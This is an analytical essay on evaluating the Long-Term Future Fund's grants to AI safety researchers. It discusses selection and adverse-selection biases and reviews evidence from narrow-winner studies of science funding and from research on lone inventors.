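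Managers then favour people with earlier achievements, which makes the grants look more effective than they are. A fund that was good at picking future leaders could have a strong record even if all of them would have led without its grants. In August 2019, the LTFF gave Stag Lynn $23,000 for a year of building technical skills. Lynn had won a gold medal in Latvia's mathematical olympiad, and Habryka considered success in such contests one of the best predictors of progress on the core problems of AI safety. MIRI had offered Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel an internship, and a MIRI researcher recommended Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics student at MIT.

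Some of the evidence came from personal relationships. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended all three, had been friends with Siegenfeld since their undergraduate years, and Lynn was living with Zhu when the fund made the grant. Zhu disclosed both connections, and Habryka wrote a second assessment of Lynn. The fund's practice was to note possible conflicts in a shared spreadsheet, where the other managers decided whether the person should withdraw from the vote. A manager who knows an applicant can know things that aren't on the application form. But people with connections also find mentors, jobs and later grants more easily, so they would tend to do better whether or not they received this grant.

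### Who drops out of the record

Organisations hire some of the strongest grantees. In the Long-Term Future Fund's March 2024 report, one manager said they believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders. A follow-up that looks only at people who are still independent misses these hires and understates how well grantees did, but counting the hires who now lead teams credits the grant with the effects of years of training and support from an employer.

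Hiring can also shorten a grant. Zhang confirmed that people who found a job partway through could return the rest of the money, and sometimes did. Employers hire other promising people before they apply for a grant, which leaves the funds with weaker applicants.

Failures are harder to find than successes. Some grantees asked for privacy, and Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced in *July 2021* that public reports had become optional for all grantees. Even before that, Sempere had struggled to tell failed projects from unpublished ones.

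Retrospectives make this worse. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, the outgoing chair, names seven grantees who stand out. Kosoy is the only independent alignment researcher among them. The others include a prediction market company, a podcast, a forecasting tournament and David Krueger, who used his grant for a university research group. We can't work out a success rate from a list like this, though it is reasonable for a departing chair to mention the best grants.

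The managers saw more of the failures. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, by an LTFF manager, describes an applicant who had already received a research grant, produced nothing, and never explained why. Among its examples, perhaps the most common reason for refusal was mediocre results from an earlier grant.

### Applicants whom other funders refused

When several funders choose from the same people, the last one's applicants may include many whom the others rejected for good reasons. This is called adverse selection, and it makes the last funder's record look worse than its judgement deserves.

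In the earlier example, a reviewer who is right 70% of the time judges 100 research directions, 20 of them promising. The reviewer approves 38, and 37% of those are promising. That leaves 62 for the second funder, only six of them promising. An equally accurate second reviewer would approve about four of the six and 17 of the other 56, so only about 20% of the second funder's grants would go to promising directions.

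Gleave said adverse selection was a big reason he hesitated to fund PhDs. Most of the students the LTFF wanted could get university or government money, so its applicants were disproportionately people other funders had rejected. He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 for a doctorate in Britain. Elders wasn't a UK citizen and was ineligible for most other funding after Brexit, so his lack of funding was weak evidence about his ability. He received five PhD offers.

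The problem gets worse when funders don't talk to each other. According to *Select examples*, several donors said they had funded a project because they were sure the LTFF would fund it and they could pay sooner. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project. Its managers often couldn't publish their reasons for a rejection, which might involve private information such as evidence of plagiarism or faked data.

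However, refusing a grant can also be a mistake. In another example, the manager was still looking into mild concerns when a different funder made the grant. None of the concerns came true, and the manager took this as a case where caution can do more harm than good.

A reply from Manifund's side argued that it might not be worth spending much to avoid adverse selection. If, out of 100 projects, one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, funding them all yields +600, and strict screening might reject the valuable one. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding them all yields −1,000, so screening matters much more. The writer suspected that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unimpressive at first. This is more plausible for a quiet theorist than for someone who would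 publicly represent the field.

Adverse selection also limits how much good a grant can do. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* points out that when projects can seek money elsewhere, a funder makes the difference only for those nobody else wanted to fund. The applicants most likely to lead are therefore often those who least need any particular grant. How strongly this applied to the LTFF is unclear. In the 2023 session, Bergal estimated that only around 10% of its higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, so many may have had no other large funder to ask.

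### Five names from a 2019 comment

In the comments on the August 2019 grants, a reader noticed that most of the LTFF's independent AI safety researchers had little or no online presence. The reader would have been most excited to fund people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, and named five examples. They suggested possible reasons the fund hadn't chosen such people, including that they weren't applying, that candidates with less online presence were better or had more credentials, and that it was easier to impress a fund manager in person.

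| Person named | Individual grant | Career since |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $30,000 in November 2019, then two more | Leads the natural abstractions agenda |
| Steve Byrnes | A year's funding from March 2021 | Leads an agenda on brain-like AI |
| Ofer G. | None known | Unclear |
| Morgan Sinclaire | None known | Unclear |
| Evan Hubinger | None known | Leads a team at Anthropic |

At least three of the five now have leading roles. Hubinger got there through jobs. Another commenter said Hubinger was working with Paul Christiano at OpenAI when the reader wrote the comment. MATS's *Evan Hubinger* lists a research fellowship at MIRI before Anthropic. He announced in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that he was leading and hiring for a new team, which tries to show how the company's alignment methods could fail.

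One of the five replied in the thread. It must have been Sinclaire, because the reply discusses Hubinger and "the first 3" as other people. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had declined Sinclaire's application in the previous round. Sinclaire described that application as fairly low-effort, sent without references or much need for the money. Sinclaire was about to apply seriously, still without references, and suspected that people may post online partly because they have no colleagues to talk to, which would also leave them with nobody to vouch for them. The LTFF's next list of 15 grants includes Wentworth but not Sinclaire.

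Habryka agreed that active online contributors were the most exciting candidates, and said the fund had received relatively few applications from them. Jan Kulveit thought most alignment researchers hardly posted on LessWrong, and that people who attended private research retreats were better on average. The grants the reader questioned offer some support for Kulveit's view, since Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the grantees with little public presence, later co-founded Timaeus.

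The list suggests that a careful reader could have recognised some future leaders before the LTFF funded them. It also shows that one of them didn't need an individual grant, but it can't show whether Wentworth or Byrnes did. Three out of five is weak evidence that public posts predict leadership, since the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 88%.

The larger problem is that the comment is interesting now only because some of the people it named became well known. Suppose 20 readers had each listed five people, and each person had a one in five chance of leading. Even if none of the readers had any special insight, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one list had three or more future leaders. A fair test would collect every such list from 2019 and follow everyone on them. The prediction may also have influenced the result, since Habryka read the comment shortly before he recommended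 Wentworth's first grant, a recommendation based partly on Wentworth's forum posts.

### Wentworth on who stays in the field

Wentworth thinks selection also affects which problems leaders work on. In a postmortem of the alignment field, he compared most of its work to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

He illustrated this with two researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, where AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge which is right. He produces small but tangible results and feels he is making progress. Bob now has results to put in a grant application, and Alice doesn't. If this happens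 often enough, people like Bob will be the ones who remain, become mentors and choose the next generation of researchers.

This affects the count of leaders because this report counts an agenda only once other people take it up. If Wentworth is right, the count partly measures how easy it was to get results, and six-month grants would add to that bias. Wentworth proposed to fix this by recruiting people with the technical background of a physics postdoc, who know more mathematical tools that might work on the hard problems. He thought people could learn most of that background on their own if they stayed motivated.

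According to one reply that disputed the example, the known objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge don't rule out either approach, and people who stop at the first obstacle may be giving up too early. If so, Bob was right to continue and Alice may have been wrong to leave.

Another compared Wentworth to researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow while the networks were steadily improving. GPT-2 was unpopular with many academics, and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how performance improves with scale. Wentworth answered that he didn't mind if 90% of the work was bad, but worried that the worst ideas spread most successfully. He was more positive about interpretability, which he thought might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. This concession is significant because Bloom and the founders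 of Timaeus lead work in or close to interpretability.

Others discussed what kind of person the hard problems need. One commenter thought the most important quality was a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before special relativity, and that people with this quality mostly select themselves. A sceptic replied that the commenter was counting only the successes, and that plenty of people may have been just as obsessed with the wrong thing. The sceptic preferred people who could fund themselves or show some progress as they went. Someone else pointed out that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters, so he hardly worked in isolation.

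Easy results may not be the only reason people left the hard problems. One commenter thought MIRI's declaration of defeat had persuaded many people that its whole approach was hopeless, so some may have left because a respected institute had given up on those problems.

I find Wentworth's account of the incentives convincing, but it depends on his own judgement of which problems matter, and he didn't say how many people are like Alice. His own career is a partial exception, since the LTFF repeatedly funded his abstract research.

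### Comparing applicants near the funding line

The best way to measure what grants do would be to compare people who just got one with people who just missed. Researchers have done this for grants in other sciences. The LTFF seems well suited to it, because its managers scored applications. The study would have to assume that the scores were consistent, as Bergal and colleagues did when they applied a new standard to old grants. Zhang warned rejected applicants that the decisions were probably very noisy. That noise would help the comparison, because luck would have decided many of the close cases.

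A researcher could compare all the applicants for alignment research grants who scored slightly above the funding cutoff with all those who scored slightly below it, after checking that the two groups had similar experience when they applied. The researcher would then follow everyone for at least five years, putting equal effort into tracing both groups. Ideally, the person judging the careers wouldn't know who had received money. Any clear difference in the share who became leaders would be good evidence of what the grants added.

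The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, so a study could also compare people who passed the old standard with later applicants who had the same scores but missed the new one. Jobs and other funding became scarcer after FTX collapsed, which could also have hurt the later applicants' prospects. To account for this, the study would need to check how much prospects changed for high-scoring applicants, whom the fund supported in both periods.

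Daniel Eth, one of the managers, said more people tended to evaluate a grant when it was close to the line, and their discussion may have picked out better candidates in ways the first score didn't reflect. It would be safer to group applicants by their first score, whatever the final decision, and adjust for the fact that some below the line got money. If some refused applicants found a similar grant elsewhere, the comparison would understate the effect. If a quarter of them did, a true difference of five percentage points would look like slightly less than four.

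Sample size is the most serious obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the opening example, 20% versus 15%, a study would need about 900 people in each group. The LTFF made only just over 820 grants, and most of those weren't close calls. With 100 people in each group, a study could detect a very large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 25%, but would probably miss a moderate one.

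Even a clear answer would apply only to borderline applicants. It would help a funder decide whether to make slightly more or fewer grants, but it wouldn't show whether someone with top scores, like Wentworth, needed the money.

The LTFF's closure makes the study harder to arrange. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that almost all of the LTFF's applications went to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed to share them with other funders. Agreeing to share an application isn't the same as agreeing to take part in a study. A new fund could ask every applicant at the start for permission to contact them again in five years, and use a lottery when it can't choose between the last few applicants.

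## What do studies of grants and solo work in other sciences show?

Researchers in other fields have compared scientists who narrowly won a grant with scientists who narrowly missed one, often over ten years or more. Nobody has done this for the LTFF. Winning usually helped people stay in research and win more funding. It had much less effect on how much they published or how often other scientists cited them.

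### Comparing narrow winners with near misses

When a funder ranks its applications and pays down the list until the money runs out, luck decides many of the cases near the line. Economists call the comparison of people on either side of it regression discontinuity, and in its simplest form the calculation is a subtraction:

effect = average outcome just above the line − average outcome just below it

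Many funders don't follow their rankings exactly, which requires an adjustment. For example, if 80% of applicants just above the line get the grant and 20% of those just below it do, crossing the line raises the chance of a grant by only 60 percentage points. If the share who later run a laboratory is six points higher above the line, the effect of the grant itself is 6 ÷ 0.6, or ten points.

Researchers can check whether luck separated the two groups. If it did, the groups' earlier records should match, and later success should not jump suddenly between neighbouring applicants who both won or both lost.

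### Why early winners keep winning

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists. Its early-career grant paid €250,000 to recent PhD graduates. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked rejected applicants. The comparison is unusually clean because the funder followed its ranking strictly.

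Later, 26% of the narrow winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near misses. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in funding than the near misses, not counting the first grant. By 2018, 10 to 16 years after they applied, 28% of the winners and 19% of the near misses were full professors. Full professorship is the closest measure of a leading role in any of these studies, because a full professor usually chooses a group's problems and supervises other people.

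Yet the grant didn't noticeably increase the winners' publications or citations. Later reviewers may have trusted people who already had a grant, or the grant may have given its winners time to write better proposals. Winners were also more likely to apply again: 59% of the narrow winners applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 40% of the near misses. The near misses hadn't left academia or moved abroad more often, so neither explains why fewer of them applied.

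Those percentages give a rough idea of how much giving up mattered. About 44% of the winners who applied for a mid-career grant got one (26 ÷ 59), compared with 25% of the near misses who applied (10 ÷ 40). If the near misses had applied as often as the winners, with the same 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%, closing almost a third of the gap. If the winners had applied as seldom as the near misses, with the same 44% success rate, about 18% of them would have won one instead of 26%, closing half of the gap.

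Sociologists call this pattern the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) looked for it in more than 100,000 applications to fourteen programmes in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain. Of the people who won an early grant, 26% won a later one from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. So most of the 11-point difference came from existing differences between the winners and the other applicants, and only a small part from winning the first grant. The study directly measures the selection effect that makes the LTFF's successes hard to interpret.

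Two points is far less than the 16 that Bol and colleagues found. Most of the funders had no strict cutoff, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate it, and only 1,699 applicants were close to it. They also had no data on grants from other funders. The Dutch programme may have had an unusually large effect because it was the main source of money for young scientists in the Netherlands.

Both studies found that discouragement matters. Traag and colleagues estimate that 36% of funded applicants of average quality applied again within five years, compared with 29% of similar applicants who were refused. Reviewers didn't give previous winners higher scores. In RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, Traag suggests that funders tell applicants who narrowly missed out how close they came and encourage them to try again. A short note to the LTFF's best refused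 applicants would have cost much less than another grant.

### Do near misses do better research?

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) followed junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for its standard project grant, which averaged $1.3 million over five years. Their sample had 561 applicants who narrowly won the grant and 623 who narrowly missed it. The two groups looked alike on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked.

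Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised an applicant's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. But those who missed and stayed published as many papers as the winners, with less NIH money, and their papers were cited more often. Over the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

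The near misses may have done better because failure taught them something or made them work harder. Or the weaker ones may have quit, raising the average of those who remained without anyone improving. Wang and colleagues tested this second explanation by removing winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained, and the near misses still did better. Choosing more novel topics, finding better collaborators, changing research direction and moving to another institution didn't explain the difference either.

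A simple calculation seems to support Wang and colleagues. Suppose everyone publishes the same number of papers and both groups would have had a hit rate of 13.3% if nobody had left. If 12% of near misses then quit, and none of them would ever have written a highly cited paper, the rate for those who stayed would rise to 13.3 ÷ 0.88, or about 15.1%, which is still below 16.1%.

However, some winners leave too, perhaps for different reasons. Suppose 20 of every 100 winners leave at random, for family reasons or a better-paid job, while 32 of every 100 near misses leave, mostly because their research is going badly. These departures would explain the whole gap if the near misses who left had an average hit rate of about 7%. Removing another 12 winners to match wouldn't correct for this. Even if those 12 had no highly cited papers, the remaining winners' rate would rise only to about 15.6%.

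Traag and colleagues make this objection, and their data support it. Among borderline applicants who later reapplied, those refused the first time had received more citations between applications than those who were funded. The difference disappeared when Traag and colleagues included borderline applicants who never reapplied, and also when they looked at people who reapplied after ten years instead of five. A reviewer whose comments appear with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* noted that the whole effect seemed to come from one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

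So it is doubtful that rejection improves anyone's research, including that of well-known alignment researchers who kept going after a funder turned them down.

### What a first fellowship adds

The LTFF's average grant of about $43,000 was much smaller than an NIH project grant. It was closer in size to the NIH's postdoctoral fellowship, which cost about $49,000 per award in 2008. The fellowship pays someone who has just finished a doctorate to develop a research project under a mentor.

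Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied everyone who applied for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1980 and 2000. They estimate that the fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. In separate work on NIH research grants worth roughly $1.7 million, they also found about one extra publication in five years. The small fellowship therefore seems to have led to about as many extra papers as a grant many times its size. A likely reason is that established scientists who miss one grant can often fund the work with another, whereas new postdocs have fewer alternatives.

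Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, were more cautious about using the threshold method. The NIH's institutes often skipped applications with good scores to fund ones that suited their priorities, so applicants on either side of the funding line might differ in ways the scores don't show. Heggeness and colleagues instead matched winners with rejected applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds.

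They found that the fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH project grant by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points. In American biomedicine, winning this grant usually marks the start of an independent research career. At about five points, the NIH had to fund about 20 fellows to add one such career. If each fellowship cost $49,000 in total, each added career cost roughly $0.8 million to $1.1 million. That happens to be close to the $1 million per added leader in the earlier example, where 15 of the fund's 20 leaders would have succeeded anyway. But winning an NIH project grant is easier than developing an agenda that other people take up, and the fellows had mentors.

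Most refused applicants could still have sought training through a postdoctoral job on a mentor's grant or another fellowship. Heggeness and colleagues therefore interpret the result as the value of developing one's own project early under a mentor's supervision. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that some independence helps, though the researchers had that independence within someone else's laboratory.

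| Study | Grant | Effect on careers or funding | Effect on papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bol and colleagues | Dutch early-career grant | 28% became full professors, against 19% of near misses | None found |
| Wang and colleagues | NIH project grant | Winners were less likely to leave the NIH system | Near misses who stayed had more highly cited papers |
| Jacob and Lefgren | NIH postdoctoral fellowship | Not covered here | About one more in five years |
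| Heggeness and colleagues | NIH postdoctoral fellowship | 4.6 to 6.1 points more likely to win a project grant | Not covered here |

More recent British evidence fits the Dutch results. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the Medical Research Council with 406 unsuccessful finalists. They weighted individuals so that the two groups matched on age, earlier publications, previous funding and other recorded characteristics. The winners later received more research income but had no more publications or citations overall.

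Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who won a similar award elsewhere. These applicants were probably among the strongest of those rejected, so leaving them out should have made the award look more effective. The study still found no overall gain in papers, which makes that finding more convincing.

Women were an exception, as those who won an award were cited more than similar women who didn't, while men showed no such difference. Of the 24 women interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during their award. Women also praised the protected research time, mentoring and leadership schemes that came with it. This extra support, which individual alignment grants usually lack, may explain the women's higher citations, though the interviews covered only winners.

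*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that grants to young Russian medical researchers had no effect on their publications, citations or completed doctorates. Its author also combined these results with studies from four other countries and found a small benefit, but it seemed to come from young scientists who already published often and would have kept improving anyway.

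### Long funding that tolerates failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding established life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, funds selected scientists for years and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles, require results agreed in advance, and are hard to renew after a failure. None of the comparisons in this section shows whether a longer grant is better than a shorter one.

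Azoulay and colleagues had no group of near misses to use, so they weighted a group of accomplished NIH-funded scientists to resemble the HHMI group, then compared how much each group changed. For example, if the HHMI group went from two highly cited papers a year to four and the NIH group went from two to three, the estimated effect would be one paper a year. The HHMI group consisted of 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, whom the study followed until 2006, according to a summary reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009).

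The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of research. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." This supports Evan Hubinger's wish to give proven alignment researchers something like tenure. Turner's case is also consistent with this, since Habryka kept recommending grants to him despite doubting his research direction.

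However, HHMI chose people who were already highly regarded. It may have seen promise that publication records didn't show, and weighting can't correct for that. HHMI's scientists also gained prestige, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference came from the length of the funding. The result also may not apply to beginners, who haven't yet shown how they would use several years of freedom.

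Even the short grants in this comparison were long by alignment standards. If the NIH-funded scientists had typical project grants, their funding lasted about five years, ten times as long as the six months common for individual alignment grants. The study did not directly examine six-month grants, but if five-year grants can discourage risky research, six-month grants probably discourage it more.

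With a fixed budget, longer grants also mean fewer grants. Another reviewer of the replication by Traag and colleagues suggested shortening fellowships from five years to four, to give more people a chance to be lucky. The reviewer acknowledged that this would increase stress and time spent applying, and thought short bridge grants for promising applicants might be a good compromise. For alignment, this suggests using short grants to find people and multi-year grants to keep those who do well, which is roughly how Wentworth's and Byrnes's funding developed.

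### Working alone

Singh and Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, use patents to argue that teams have fewer very poor results and more breakthroughs than people who work alone. In their account, colleagues reject bad ideas before anyone spends much time on them, and they bring different knowledge, which allows more new combinations. This challenges the assumption in an earlier example that people who work alone do worse on average but vary more, so that they produce more than their share of outstanding work.

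The result in that example depends heavily on the assumption that solo researchers vary more than others. If they had the same lower average but varied no more than anyone else, only 0.6% of them would do outstanding work, instead of 4.8%. The commenter who credited independent researchers with most of the best alignment work would then need another explanation, such as unusually able people choosing to work alone.

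Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, agree that earlier studies consistently found lone inventors did worse than teams, but they think this depends on the invention. When an invention had to fit together as a whole and could not be neatly divided among different people, lone inventors who had collaborated before could do better than teams. Over the long run, past collaboration also helped lone inventors more than it helped teams.

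Work on a new theory of abstraction or optimisation is probably hard to divide in this way, at least early on, so conceptual alignment research may be one of the better subjects for working alone. Training and testing a large model is much easier to divide. The finding about past collaboration supports learning research in a group before going independent, as Byrnes did.

Both studies define "alone" narrowly. A lone inventor is the only person named on a patent, but may still have an employer, a laboratory and colleagues. Many independent alignment researchers have none of these. If lone inventors fall behind teams even with that support, researchers without it may fall further behind, although patents are a poor guide to whether a theory is good.

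There is less evidence on mentors. Heggeness and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Levitt of people who held the NIH postdoctoral fellowship in the early 1990s. Women whose mentors had a higher h-index were more likely to win an NIH grant later. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Well-cited mentors can also choose the most promising postdocs, so the mentoring itself may not explain the difference.

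Heggeness and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Blume-Kohout, which found that graduate students paid to assist on a research project were more likely to get research jobs than those on fellowships or training grants. They call this surprising, since fellowships are usually harder to win. Students who assist on a project have to work closely with a group, while a fellowship can leave them freer to work independently. The result slightly supports Adam Gleave's view that people learn research through apprenticeship.

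### How far the results apply to independent researchers

Almost everyone in the grant studies was affiliated with a university or research institute. NIH postdoctoral applicants needed a mentor and a host institution. The studies compare researchers who had an institution and a particular grant with researchers who had an institution but not that grant. None of them tests how researchers do without an institution.

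An individual alignment grant could be more or less effective than the Dutch grants. Dutch applicants who were refused often still had jobs, whereas Richard Möhn couldn't afford to take his place at AI Safety Camp, so money should matter more to someone in his position. But the Dutch winners could also use their grants in laboratories where people read their drafts and corrected their mistakes, while Möhn's nine months of funding gave him little besides time.

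These studies help a funder decide what size of effect to look for. The Dutch grant raised the share of full professors from 19% to 28%. If alignment grants raised the share of people in leading roles as much, a study would need about 345 people on each side of the funding line for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The LTFF had too few borderline applicants for that. If the effect were closer to the two percentage points that Traag and colleagues found, no study of this field could detect it.

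Such a study should also record career outcomes as well as publications. In the Netherlands, the grant helped people become professors without increasing their output, so counting only papers would have missed the benefit. Part of that benefit may have come from universities preferring to promote people who bring in grants. Independent alignment researchers have no university to promote them, so a grant from the LTFF would help them lead agendas only if it improved their work or persuaded other people to join them.
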